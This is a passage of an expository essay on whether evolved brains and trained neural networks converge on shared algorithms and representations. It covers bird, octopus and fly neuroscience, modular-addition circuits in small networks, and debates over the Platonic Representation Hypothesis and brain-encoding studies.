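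*Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs*, a more recent paper, still describes the competing accounts of how vertebrate brains evolved as unresolved. Separate origin would be the more interesting result for the universality claim, but it would show only that evolution produced similar wiring twice. Brains with similar wiring can run different algorithms if their connections differ in strength.

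Recordings from active neurons are better evidence about algorithms. Birds have no prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that mammals use for planning and working memory, but an area at the back of their pallium, the nidopallium caudolaterale, seems to do similar work. Helen Ditz and Andreas Nieder recorded from it in 2015 while crows judged whether two displays had the same number of dots. Some neurons fired most for a particular number, such as three, and less for the numbers next to it. Neurons tuned to larger numbers were less precise, as in monkeys. *“Prefrontal” Neuronal Foundations of Visual Asymmetries in Pigeons* lists similar matches with monkeys for working memory, decisions and abstract rules.

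*Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* reports a proposal that a few features may be hard to replace in any clever brain, including an area like the prefrontal cortex, many neurons for combining information, and a dense supply of dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward. Birds and mammals seem to have developed these features separately, which supports the proposal. But both groups inherited dopamine itself from a common ancestor, and two lineages are too few to show that no other arrangement would work.

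### Octopuses

The last common ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates lived more than 550 million years ago and was probably a small wormlike animal with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses have about 500 million neurons, roughly seven times as many as a mouse brain, and can open jars and learn their way through mazes.

About two thirds of these neurons are in the arms. In 2001 German Sumbre and colleagues cut the connection between an arm and the brain, then electrically stimulated the nerve cord inside the arm. A bend travelled along the arm towards the tip, extending it almost as an intact animal would. So the brain can start the movement and leave the details, such as the position of each part of the arm, to the neurons there. People rely on their spinal cords in a similar way for some movements, but much less.

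Sumbre's team later found that an octopus arm, which has no bones and can bend almost anywhere, moves like a human arm when it brings food to the mouth. The octopus stiffens the arm into segments and bends it at temporary joints, much as a person bends the shoulder, elbow and wrist. This makes the movement easier to control, because only a few angles have to change. To form the "elbow", one wave of muscle activity travels from the base of the arm and another from the food, and the joint forms where they meet. Octopuses and people have therefore converged on the same solution but reach it by different procedures, so this case supports the second grade of universality, shared problems, much better than the third.

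The evidence on memory is also mixed. Octopuses learn poorly without the vertical lobe, a part of the brain with about 25 million tiny neurons. Connections in this lobe become stronger with use, as they do in the mammalian hippocampus, but Binyamin Hochner and colleagues found that the octopus doesn't need the receptor that usually triggers this change in mammals. In 2023 Flavie Bidel, Yaron Meirovitch and colleagues reconstructed part of the lobe's wiring from electron microscope images. Most of the tiny neurons received input from only one other neuron, whereas a typical neuron in the hippocampus has thousands of inputs.

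Nobody yet knows what algorithms these circuits run. Recording from an octopus's brain is difficult because the animal has no skull to attach equipment to and can reach any part of its body to pull the equipment off. Tamar Gutnick and colleagues published the first recordings from the brains of freely moving octopuses in 2023. Some of the activity resembled patterns in mammals and some did not, but the researchers could not link it to particular behaviours.

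### A ring that tracks heading

The best example of very different brains using the same algorithm involves a simpler ability, knowing which way one is facing. In 1984 James Ranck described neurons in rats that each fire when the animal's head points in one direction, wherever the animal is. The neurons keep working for a while in the dark, so the brain must be updating its estimate of direction from the animal's movements.

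In 1995 William Skaggs and colleagues proposed a model of how it might do this. Imagine the neurons on a ring, in the order of the directions they prefer. Each one excites its neighbours and inhibits those further away. In a simple version, the strength of the connection between two neurons whose preferred directions differ by an angle *d* is:

*w* = *b* cos *d* − *a*

If *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 1, neurons 20 degrees apart excite each other with a strength of 0.44, and those on opposite sides of the ring inhibit each other with a strength of 1.5. A group of active neighbours therefore keeps itself going and silences the rest of the ring, leaving a single bump of activity at the current heading. In the model, two more sets of neurons move the bump. One is active during left turns and the other during right turns, and each passes activity to ring neurons slightly further round in the direction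 of the turn.

Skaggs and colleagues put the neurons on a ring to explain the model, and nobody has found a physical ring like it in rats. But in 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman found one in the fruit fly. They held a fly's head still under a microscope while the fly walked on a floating ball, and watched neurons in a doughnut-shaped structure in its brain. A single bump of activity moved round the doughnut as the fly turned, even in the dark.

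The neurons could produce a moving bump by copying a signal from elsewhere, so the bump alone would not prove that the fly uses this algorithm. In 2017 Sung Soo Kim and colleagues used light to activate neurons at another point on the ring. The original bump disappeared, and a new one stayed at that point after the light went off, as the model predicts if the neurons compete. The same year, two other teams found neurons that move the bump around the ring when the fly turns. Their connections are offset in the way Skaggs and colleagues had proposed, and later wiring maps of the fly's brain confirmed this arrangement.

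Rishidev Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019) found that the combined activity of the heading neurons in mice also traces out a ring, even during sleep, when the animal receives little information about its surroundings. This is weaker evidence than the fly's, because directions form a circle and any accurate record of them will be circular. The ring's persistence during sleep suggests that the circuit itself maintains it, but researchers have not traced the connections in mammals as completely as in flies.

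Flies and rodents seem unlikely to have inherited a shared heading algorithm from a common ancestor. Nicholas Strausfeld and Frank Hirth argued in 2013 that the region of the fly's brain containing the ring shares an origin with the basal ganglia of vertebrates, which help select actions. But rodents seem to generate their heading signal mostly outside the basal ganglia. If flies and rodents do use the same algorithm, they probably arrived at it separately, even though a fly's brain has about 100,000 neurons and a rodent's has tens of millions. The universality claim predicts this, but the example covers only a task that involves a single number and has few good solutions, and planning and language may have many more.

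### Whether the cortex runs one learning procedure

Another argument for universality is based on the mammalian cortex alone. In 1978 the American neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that all parts of the neocortex perform the same basic operation. On this view, visual cortex differs from auditory cortex mainly because it receives its signals from the eyes. If one procedure can learn to see, hear and plan, intelligence may need only that procedure and enough experience. Engineers could then find the procedure without working out everything the cortex learns.

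Experiments on ferrets gave this idea its best-known support. Ferrets are born with immature brains, so researchers can redirect nerve fibres that are still growing. Jitendra Sharma, Alessandra Angelucci and Mriganka Sur (2000) studied ferrets that surgeons had operated on soon after birth. The surgeons had removed the usual targets of the fibres from the eyes and cut off the sound signals that normally reach the auditory part of the thalamus. The fibres from the eyes then grew into the auditory thalamus, which passed visual signals on to the auditory cortex.

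When the ferrets grew up, neurons in their auditory cortex responded to lines at particular angles, about as selectively as neurons in normal visual cortex. Neurons that responded to similar angles formed clusters, as they normally do in visual cortex, but their arrangement was less orderly. In a companion experiment, Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur rewired only one side of the brain. They taught the ferrets to go to one spout after a sound and another after a light that the normal side processed. When they showed a light that only the rewired side processed, the ferrets went to the spout for lights. Their vision through the rewired side was less sharp than normal.

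Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, used the ferrets in 2015 to argue that the brain is a "universal learning machine". He proposed that genes specify a general learning procedure, a reward system, a rough layout and a few simple circuits, and that the brain learns almost everything else. He also cited blind people who navigate by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, which they process partly in visual cortex. Cannell concluded that data largely determines what a learner becomes, so a machine with a similarly general learning procedure and similar experience could end up with a mind like a human one. He thought such machines might arrive around the time artificial networks matched the brain's computing power, so his argument supports both the universality claim and the order claim.

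The ferrets are limited evidence because auditory and visual cortex in one animal develop from the same genome and contain similar cells. They might therefore share a procedure even if many others would work equally well. The poorer map and blurrier vision also suggest that auditory cortex is not quite as good as visual cortex at learning to see.

In 2023 the neuroscientists Tamar Makin and John Krakauer went further and rejected the usual reading of these experiments. They argued that the cortex never takes on a wholly new function, even early in life, and that a region given new inputs only uses abilities it already has. Auditory and visual cortex both have to detect patterns that spread across a sheet of receptors, so auditory cortex may already have been able to process lines. This explains the ferret results without a universal procedure, but it leaves open how general those existing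 abilities are.

In *Science* in 2014, Gary Marcus, Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean questioned whether the cortex is built from a single standard circuit. According to *On intelligence*, a PLOS Blogs article, they argued that nearly four decades of research had produced no agreement that such a circuit exists, and little evidence that one could account for everything the cortex does. They suggested that the cortex might instead contain many kinds of elementary unit, like the basic instructions in a microprocessor. One might hold an item in memory, another might route signals between regions and a third might recognise patterns. If so, engineers would have several mechanisms to find, and could copy some in machines and replace others.

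Later surveys of cells partly support them. Bosiljka Tasic and colleagues (2018) sorted cells from two distant parts of the mouse cortex, one for vision and one involved in planning movements, by their active genes. The two areas shared most types of inhibitory neuron, but most of the excitatory types were specific to one area. Birds and mammals differ in roughly the same way. The differences between the two mouse areas count against the idea that the cortex is identical everywhere, but they don't refute Mountcastle's proposal, because cells with different active genes could still follow the same learning rule.

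### Why the comparison with machines is harder

Only a few lineages have evolved complex behaviour, and not fully independently. Birds, mammals, octopuses and insects all inherited neurons, many of the same chemical signals and the proteins that let neurons produce electrical pulses. Similar circuits may keep evolving in these animals because such circuits are easy to make from neurons, whether or not they would be easy to make from other materials. Leonid Moroz has argued that comb jellies, a group of simple sea animals, evolved neurons separately. Many biologists dispute this, and comb jellies' behaviour isn't complex enough for a useful comparison.

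All these animals also evolved on one planet, where they had to find food, avoid predators and control a body. That matters less for machines meant to work in the same world. A bigger difficulty is that brains have physical limits that computers don't share. A brain has to grow its own wiring, fit inside a head and run on the energy from food. A chip can send signals much faster than a nerve fibre, and a data centre can use far more power than any animal. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues suggest that bird and mammal circuits became alike because evolution selected both for efficiency. If a circuit evolved twice because it saves wiring or energy, engineers may have little reason to arrive at it. They are more likely to arrive at the heading ring, because much of its design follows from the fact that directions form a circle, which is equally true for a robot.

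## Whether separately trained networks converge

Researchers can train a network many times, changing only the random starting weights, or only the examples, the measure of error or the architecture (the arrangement of the units), and compare the results. Nobody can rerun the evolution of the octopus with one condition changed. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that experimenters can also record every weight and every unit's activity throughout training. Networks therefore provide a cleaner test of the universality claim than animals do, and a much larger sample.

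### Parts that recur

In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues proposed that networks trained on similar tasks learn the same features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that part of a network responds to, such as a curve in a photograph. A circuit is a group of features and the weights that connect them. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) reports that Olah and colleagues found that many image networks use analogous circuits to detect curves and to detect places where fine detail borders a smooth area, such as the edge of an object in front of a blurred background.

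Both kinds are in the early layers, the groups of units that process the image first, where networks seem to resemble one another most. In 2015 Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi joined the front of one image network to the back of another through a simple trained connection. The combined network still worked well, even when one network had learned from photographs of objects and the other from photographs of places. Early layers were more interchangeable than later ones. The small patches of an image that early layers process may contain few things worth detecting, so these layers, like the heading ring, are an easy case for the universality claim.

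### One task, several algorithms

To see whether networks converge on a whole algorithm, researchers need a task small enough that they can work out everything each network does. One such task is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 55 + 71 gives 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113.

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network had learned these sums. As *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, the network does not divide by 113 and keep the remainder. It treats each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles. It then gives each possible answer *c* to the sum *a* + *b* a score of roughly:

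score(*c*) = Σ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), summed over a few values of *k*

For the right answer, every angle in the formula is a whole number of turns, so every cosine is 1, its highest value. The value of *k* sets how many times the numbers wind round the circle. With *k* = 1 alone, the wrong answer 14 would score 0.998, almost as much as the right answer, 13, but with *k* = 40 it would score −0.61. The network uses five values of *k* at once, and only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

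Chughtai and colleagues tested whether networks solve related tasks in the same way. In one task, a network was given two rearrangements of five objects and had to name the single rearrangement, out of 120, that has the same effect as doing one after the other. The network learned to turn each rearrangement into a matrix (a grid of numbers), multiply the two matrices and pick the answer whose matrix matched the product. Adding angles is a special case of this method, because a matrix can describe a rotation.

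The network could use several different sets of matrices. The smallest set uses single numbers, +1 for a rearrangement that takes an even number of swaps and −1 for one that takes an odd number. Multiplying these signs rules out half the answers. A set of four-by-four matrices can identify the answer exactly. The network the team studied most closely used both sets. When the team deleted the activity that held the product of the four-by-four matrices, the network's error rose from almost zero to worse than guessing. When they deleted activity that played no part in the method, the network did as well as before or better.

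The team then trained networks with two different architectures on seven tasks of this kind, four times each, and every network used the method. But when they trained 50 networks on the five-object task with different random seeds, the networks learned different sets of matrices, and different numbers of sets. Chughtai and colleagues had expected that networks would usually learn the simplest sets that could solve the task, but many learned larger ones. Their results support what they call weak universality, in which networks share principles but apply them somewhat arbitrarily, and count against strong universality, in which the same features and circuits appear every time.

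Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found a bigger difference within modular addition itself. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) shows that small changes to a network's design or starting weights can lead it to a different algorithm for the same sums. The "clock" algorithm adds the angles. The "pizza" algorithm finds the midpoint of the straight line between the two numbers on the circle. The direction of that point from the centre gives the average of the two angles, which the network uses to compute the answer. If the two numbers lie almost opposite each other, the midpoint is close to the centre and its direction is hard to read. A pizza network is therefore less confident about such pairs, while a clock network is about equally confident about all pairs. Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the algorithms apart, much as Marr and Poggio had judged their stereo algorithms by how they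 failed.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) nevertheless describes clock and pizza networks as using versions of one algorithm. In both, each group of units narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers. In one pizza network that worked with 59 numbers, for example, units that responded strongly to one number also responded strongly to the numbers four places away. Other groups have different spacings, and only one number fits them all. The procedure resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders.

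Whether these networks share an algorithm therefore depends on how much detail the description includes. A coarser description makes the universality claim easier to defend but explains less about how a system works, and the coarsest descriptions only restate the problem. The tasks are also tiny, and Chughtai and colleagues did not test whether their results apply to larger networks that do practical work.

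### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Researchers can't yet work out the complete algorithm of a large network, so they usually compare such networks by their representations. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall. Photographs and sentences are like the shadows, and according to the hypothesis, networks that learn enough from either will end up representing the same world.

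Two networks may have different numbers of units, and their units have no common order, so Huh and colleagues compared which inputs each network treats as similar. Their measure, called mutual nearest neighbours, has four steps:

1. Give both networks the same inputs. For a vision model and a language model, use pictures and their captions.
2. For each input, list the *k* other inputs with the closest representations in each network.
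3. Count the inputs that appear on both lists and divide by *k*.
4. Average the result over all inputs.

If *k* is 10, a photograph of a harbour scores 0.2 when two of the ten pictures closest to it have captions among the ten closest to its own caption. Two networks with identical neighbours for every picture would score 1.

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models. Those that did well on a range of tasks had more similar representations than those that did badly. They then compared vision models with language models using captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more often the captions it represented similarly belonged to pictures that the vision models also represented similarly. But the highest score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap was noise or a real difference.

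They gave three reasons to expect convergence: fewer representations suit many tasks than suit a few, larger networks can get closer to the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. They also proved that some learners converge in an idealised world. These learners make the similarity between two things *a* and *b* equal, apart from a constant, to:

log( *P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) × *P*(*b*)) )

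Here *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that the two occur close together, and *P*(*a*) and *P*(*b*) are the probabilities that each occurs. If snow and skis each appear in 1% of scenes and together in 0.5%, they occur together 50 times as often as they would by chance, so the learner treats them as similar. If every event has exactly one picture and exactly one sentence, this ratio is the same in pictures as in text, and both learners learn the same similarities.

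Real pictures and sentences don't match one to one. A picture can have many captions, and Huh and colleagues note that a statement like "I believe in the freedom of speech" is easy to write but hard to show in an image. So their proof gives a reason to expect some convergence between real networks, but it doesn't show how much.

### How much similarity chance produces

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that common measures of similarity can give high scores to networks that have nothing in common. One cause is width, the number of units in a layer. Over a limited number of inputs, any unit in one network will correlate slightly with any unit in another by chance, just as two people tossing coins rarely match on exactly half their tosses. For *n* inputs, the average squared correlation between unrelated units is 1/(*n* − 1), which is tiny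 when *n* is large. But spectral measures, which compare the overall pattern of similarities among all the inputs, in effect add it up over every pair of units, and wider networks have more pairs.

The most widely used spectral measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1. Unrelated networks score above 0 by chance, and this chance score grows roughly in proportion to their width (the number of units) divided by the number of inputs, at least while that ratio is small. In the simplest case, where the units within each network vary independently, two unrelated networks with 256 units each would score about 0.2 on 1,024 inputs, and two with 1,024 units each would score about 0.5. More capable models tend to be wider, so their scores could rise even if the models were not converging.

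Mutual nearest neighbours doesn't have this problem. With 1,024 inputs, each has 1,023 possible neighbours. If two networks are unrelated, an input on one network's list of ten has a 10/1,023 chance of being on the other's list too. The expected overlap is therefore about 1%, however wide the networks are, so even a score of 0.16 is well above chance.

Depth inflates scores as well. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so researchers usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the best score arising by chance will usually be higher for the deeper networks. When Gröger and colleagues tested this with layers made of random numbers, the best CKA score rose as they added layers.

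Their correction, null calibration, measures the chance level directly. They leave each network's representations alone but shuffle the pairing of the inputs, so that the harbour photograph might go with the caption of a portrait. Any similarity that remains is due to chance. They repeat this many times, using the same shuffle for every layer and keeping the best pair of layers each time, so the chance level also allows for picking the best match. They then set a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and convert the real score *s* into:

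calibrated score = (*s* − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if *s* is below τ

A raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.56 if the threshold is 0.1, but only 0.2 if the threshold is 0.5.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures and following the method of Huh and colleagues. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA scores no longer rose systematically with model size. Other global measures lost their trends too, but for mutual nearest neighbours the correlation stayed near 0.85. As capability rose, the models agreed more about which inputs were neighbours, but not about how far apart those neighbours were.

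Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on local neighbourhoods. It is weaker than the Platonic one, because networks can agree on which inputs are neighbours without agreeing on all the distances between them. They also noted that a lack of evidence for global convergence does not rule it out.

### How fine the agreement is

Even agreement about neighbours can be coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that 1,024 pictures are too few to show fine detail. If the set has only a few cars, both networks will list them as neighbours because nothing else is closer. In a much larger set, a vision model may match a car with another car photographed from the same angle, while a language model matches the car's caption with another caption about the same make.

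When Koepke and colleagues searched for neighbours among 15 million inputs instead of 1,024, the overlap between a vision model's neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In the larger sets, the overlap between two vision models or two language models was still between 0.35 and 0.62. The overlap between vision and language held steady only when the number of neighbours grew with the set, to 1% of the inputs. Longer captions improved the match, but the benefit levelled off at 100 to 250 words, so brief captions explain only part of the gap. The link between capability and similarity also weakened, as newer language models did better on tests of reasoning and knowledge without becoming more like the vision models.

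*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replied in September to Gröger and colleagues. It pointed out that mutual nearest neighbours is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. To separate these two differences, the paper used a measure that is global but ignores exact distances. This measure is based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. For 1,024 inputs the tree has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common.

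This overlap remained after calibration and generally rose with capability. When You and colleagues also required the lengths of the shared links to match, the agreement weakened and the trend with capability flattened. The same happened with neighbours. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

In October, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argued in *From Plato to Aristotle* that these studies disagree partly because they test different criteria. They call one criterion stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first must also pass the second. Agreement on all distances is the strongest, and agreement on neighbours is much weaker. Some criteria can't be ranked against each other, since two models can share all their neighbours but not their spanning tree, or the reverse. The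 criteria therefore form a lattice rather than a single ranking. Under the Platonic hypothesis, models should agree on the strongest criterion, but the main evidence for it is neighbour overlap, which is one of the weakest.

Shi and colleagues also questioned each study's evidence. The global measure used by You and colleagues relies on a spanning tree, which always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Such links made up about 88% of those the vision and language models shared, so the global measure mostly repeats a local one. The collapse that Koepke and colleagues found is at least partly due to scale, because an input's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger set.

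Their criticism of null calibration matters more, because the case against global convergence depends on it. They found that calibrating the best match over all layers can itself remove a trend. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, it changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they instead used a fixed layer, in the middle or at the end of the network, the trend kept its direction. They therefore consider global convergence an open question.

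*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that researchers also have not agreed on what the shared representation would be. In late October Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun published a proposed proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis for JEPAs, networks that learn to predict the representation of one part of an input from another. *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026) challenged it in November. So far the evidence supports partial agreement between vision and language models, well above chance, but not a single representation that all capable networks share.

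A score for a whole network can also hide differences between its parts. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) broke down the representations of each of 162 vision models into 50 dimensions. A dimension might have high values for pictures of animals and low values for everything else. They measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in other models. Most models had some dimensions that were widespread and others that were largely specific to that model.

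People could see what the pictures had in common for nearly all of the most widespread dimensions, which mostly grouped pictures by kind of object. They could not make sense of 78% of the least widespread dimensions. But these dimensions contributed as much to a model's own pattern of similarities as the widespread ones, so they weren't noise. Architecture, training objective, training data and size did not explain which dimensions recurred.

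### Equal outputs, different internals

Two networks can also do exactly the same thing with different representations. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Akarsh Kumar and colleagues studied small networks that each draw one picture, such as a skull, by calculating a colour for every point. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which variants to develop further. Kumar and colleagues gave the others the same architecture and used ordinary training to teach them to draw the same pictures.

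The networks produced almost identical images but worked differently inside. In the bred skull network, changing a single weight could open the mouth or close an eye. In the trained one, such changes distorted the picture in ways that made little sense. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation "fractured" because it stores one regularity, such as the skull's symmetry, in several disconnected pieces, and "entangled" because the same units mix unrelated parts of the picture. They suspect that large models have the same fault but demonstrated it only in small ones.

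These networks show that how a system reaches a solution can affect how that solution works, which matters when comparing an evolved brain with a trained network. They don't refute the Platonic hypothesis, because Huh and colleagues expect convergence only in networks that handle many tasks, and drawing one picture is a single narrow task.

### Shared data and shared designs

The comparisons of large networks face a problem much like that of telling convergence from inheritance in animals. Vision and language models learn largely from the internet, where people post photographs of things that interest them and write about the same things. Koepke and colleagues note that we should expect broad agreement on categories from overlapping internet data. Two networks might group dogs together because dogs form a natural group, or because both networks learned the human habit of grouping them. The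 evidence from vision and language models can't separate these explanations.

The networks' designs also have a common origin. Most large models use one of a few architectures, and nearly all learn through backpropagation. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often aim for human-like systems, and that designs can succeed because they suit the available chips, an effect known as the "hardware lottery". Mahner and colleagues found the same dimensions in networks with quite different designs, which suggests that architecture isn't the whole explanation. But those networks still learned from pictures that people chose to take.

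A stronger test would use data that people had not selected or described, such as recordings from sensors unlike human senses. The experiments on modular addition already avoid human data, because the answers follow from arithmetic alone. The networks in those experiments learned related algorithms, which supports a loose form of universality, but many details differed even between networks with the same architecture and data.

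## Whether trained networks match recordings from brains

Networks may form similar representations because engineers designed them alike and trained them on the same human data. Brains are a better test of the universality claim because genes control their development and most neuroscientists doubt that they learn by backpropagation. If brains and networks still form the same representations, the most likely reason is that the task or the world favours those representations.

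### How the standard experiment works

Most comparisons use an encoding model, which predicts brain activity from a network's activity. In a typical experiment on vision, researchers:

1. Show a monkey or a person many pictures, several times each, and average each recorded neuron's responses to each picture.
2. Run the same pictures through a trained network and record the activity of the units in one layer.
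3. Use most of the pictures to fit a linear map for each neuron. The map gives every unit a weight, chosen so that the weighted sum of the units' activity comes as close as possible to the neuron's response.
4. Use the map to predict the neuron's responses to the remaining pictures, and correlate the predictions with the recordings.

Experiments on language work the same way but use sentences. Researchers can rarely implant electrodes in people, so they mostly use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in small blocks of tissue, each containing many thousands of neurons.

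A neuron's response to the same picture varies from one viewing to the next. Even a perfect model couldn't predict this random variation, so researchers compare a model's score with the noise ceiling, the highest score a perfect model could reach. To estimate it, they split the repeated viewings into two halves and correlate the neuron's average responses in one half with those in the other. This correlation is the neuron's reliability. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, used data from 168 recording sites in macaque monkeys, averaged over 50 viewings of each picture. They corrected each correlation *r* with the formula:

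corrected *r* = *r* / √(reliability of the neuron × reliability of the predictions)

Suppose a neuron's responses have a reliability of 0.81 and correlate at 0.63 with a network's noise-free predictions. Dividing 0.63 by 0.9, the square root of the reliability, gives a corrected correlation of 0.7. Squaring that gives 0.49, so the network explains 49% of the variance that any model could explain.

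Researchers use a linear map because it can do little computing of its own. If it predicts a neuron well, the network must already contain the relevant information in a fairly direct form. But the map can still combine thousands of units, which makes the test lenient. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) compared networks' predictions for V1, the first visual area of the cortex. A network with random weights did much worse than a trained one when the map could use only a few units, but the gap was smaller when it could use hundreds. The paper also points out that two networks can make identical predictions even if one has a single unit that behaves like the neuron and the other needs a mixture of all its units.

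### Networks that predict visual neurons

Daniel Yamins and colleagues published the best-known early result in 2014. They compared many networks with recordings from two areas of the macaque brain: V4, partway along the pathway that supports object recognition, and the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, at the end of it. Networks that were better at categorising objects generally predicted the responses of IT neurons better. The team trained its best network without brain data. The network's last layer explained about half of the explainable variance in IT, while an intermediate layer predicted V4 better than the last layer did.

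Later researchers used networks to control neurons. In 2019 Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo used a network to design pictures that should make chosen V4 neurons fire as strongly as possible. The pictures looked like abstract textures, but many of the neurons responded more strongly to them than to any natural photograph the team tried. A network that fit the original recordings only by chance would probably not have produced such pictures.

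These networks might resemble the brain because their designers borrowed a layered structure from the visual system and gave them a task that primates perform. But if the universality claim is right, very different networks should match the brain too. Chen and Bonner (2025) tested this in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, using more than 200,000 dimensions from networks with varied architectures and training tasks. They measured how well other networks could predict each dimension, and how well it matched fMRI recordings from people who viewed the same pictures.

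The dimensions that appeared in many networks were also the ones that most resembled activity in the human brain. Chen and Bonner could reduce a network to fewer than ten of its most widespread dimensions with little effect on its similarity to the brain. In Mahner and colleagues' 162 vision models, widespread dimensions also predicted the activity of macaque IT neurons and people's judgements of similarity better than model-specific ones did.

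Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues (2024) selected some sentences and pictures that high-performing networks represented in similar ways, and others that the networks represented differently. The networks predicted brain responses better for the first group. Because the team selected the items using only the networks, this is good evidence that brains share whatever the networks have in common. The result doesn't explain why they share it, and the networks had all learned from human text or photographs.

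*Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study on the universalist side. It describes the similarity between brains and AI as convergent evolution, like the separate evolution of eyes in vertebrates and octopuses. The team used fMRI recordings from four people who had viewed thousands of photographs. They gave the photographs to 594 vision models and a caption for each photograph to 36 language models, then measured each model's similarity to the brain with centred kernel alignment (CKA). Models that did better on standard tests tended to be more similar to the brain, with a correlation of 0.53 for vision models and 0.89 for language models.

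Shen and colleagues also followed some models through training. In the language models, similarity to the brain levelled off after about 10% of training, whereas the models needed at least that long to reach half of their best test scores. In the middle layers, similarity fell somewhat as training went on. The team suggests that brain-like representations may be a stepping stone to better performance. But if similarity stops rising while a model continues to improve, it evidently doesn't measure much of what makes the model better.

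CKA's bias towards wide networks may also account for part of the correlation of 0.89. The scores were almost identical for all four people, with correlations of at least 0.997. Shen and colleagues attribute this agreement to universal principles of computation, but a bias that depended only on a model's width would produce it too. The study also provides little evidence about how people process language, because the participants looked at photographs and only the models received sentences.

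### Predicting the network from the brain

A network can predict neurons well and still contain much that the brain lacks. For example, a network with one unit that responds to faces and a thousand that respond to background details could perfectly predict a neuron that responds to faces, but that neuron's activity would be almost useless for predicting the other thousand units. The usual score, forward predictivity, measures only how well the network predicts the neurons, while reverse predictivity measures how well the neurons predict the network's units.

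Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar introduced this second measure in *Reverse Predictivity*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in March 2026. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), they used 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object, such as bears, cars and chairs, against various backgrounds. Another 300 pictures showed the same objects as outlines, drawings and other artistic variations. Electrodes recorded from 288 sites in the IT cortex of two macaques.

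Networks that explained about 50% of the variance in the neurons often contained many units that the neurons could not predict. But when Muzellec and Kar used one monkey's neurons to predict the other's, the predictions worked about equally well in both directions. They concluded that the networks represent things in ways that the monkeys' brains do not.

The units that the neurons could predict were also more useful for predicting behaviour. The monkeys and 80 people had to tell the ten kinds of object apart in all 45 possible pairs. Muzellec and Kar (2025) reported in *Beyond One-Way Mapping*, an earlier conference abstract, that the best-matched tenth of a network's units predicted these choices better than the worst-matched tenth. The difference between the two directions appeared in four quite different architectures and was larger in some networks that did well on the usual test. According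 to Exame's *A IA pode enxergar o mundo de um jeito diferente do cérebro* (2026), increasing a network's capacity or training it for a single task improved forward predictivity but reduced reverse predictivity.

One possible explanation is that the electrodes missed the neurons that correspond to some of the network's units. IT contains millions of neurons, so 288 sites are a tiny sample. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025), Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues also recommend mapping in both directions, and they say that the effect of such sampling needs further study. The comparison between monkeys is some evidence against this explanation, because it shows that sparse recordings don't always make the two directions unequal. But this comparison alone can't rule the explanation out, because the recordings are sparse in both monkeys, whereas researchers can record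 every unit in a network.

Kostousov and colleagues showed that training can reduce the asymmetry. A network's activity varies along many independent directions, some of which account for much more of the variance than others. If researchers rank the directions by variance, the variance of the direction ranked *i* is roughly proportional to:

*i*^(−α)

The tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first when α is 1, and about a thirtieth when α is 1.5. Kostousov and colleagues added a penalty during training that pushed α towards a chosen value. In the networks with the highest α, between 1.2 and 1.6, reverse predictivity rose from 12% to 29%, although forward predictivity fell.

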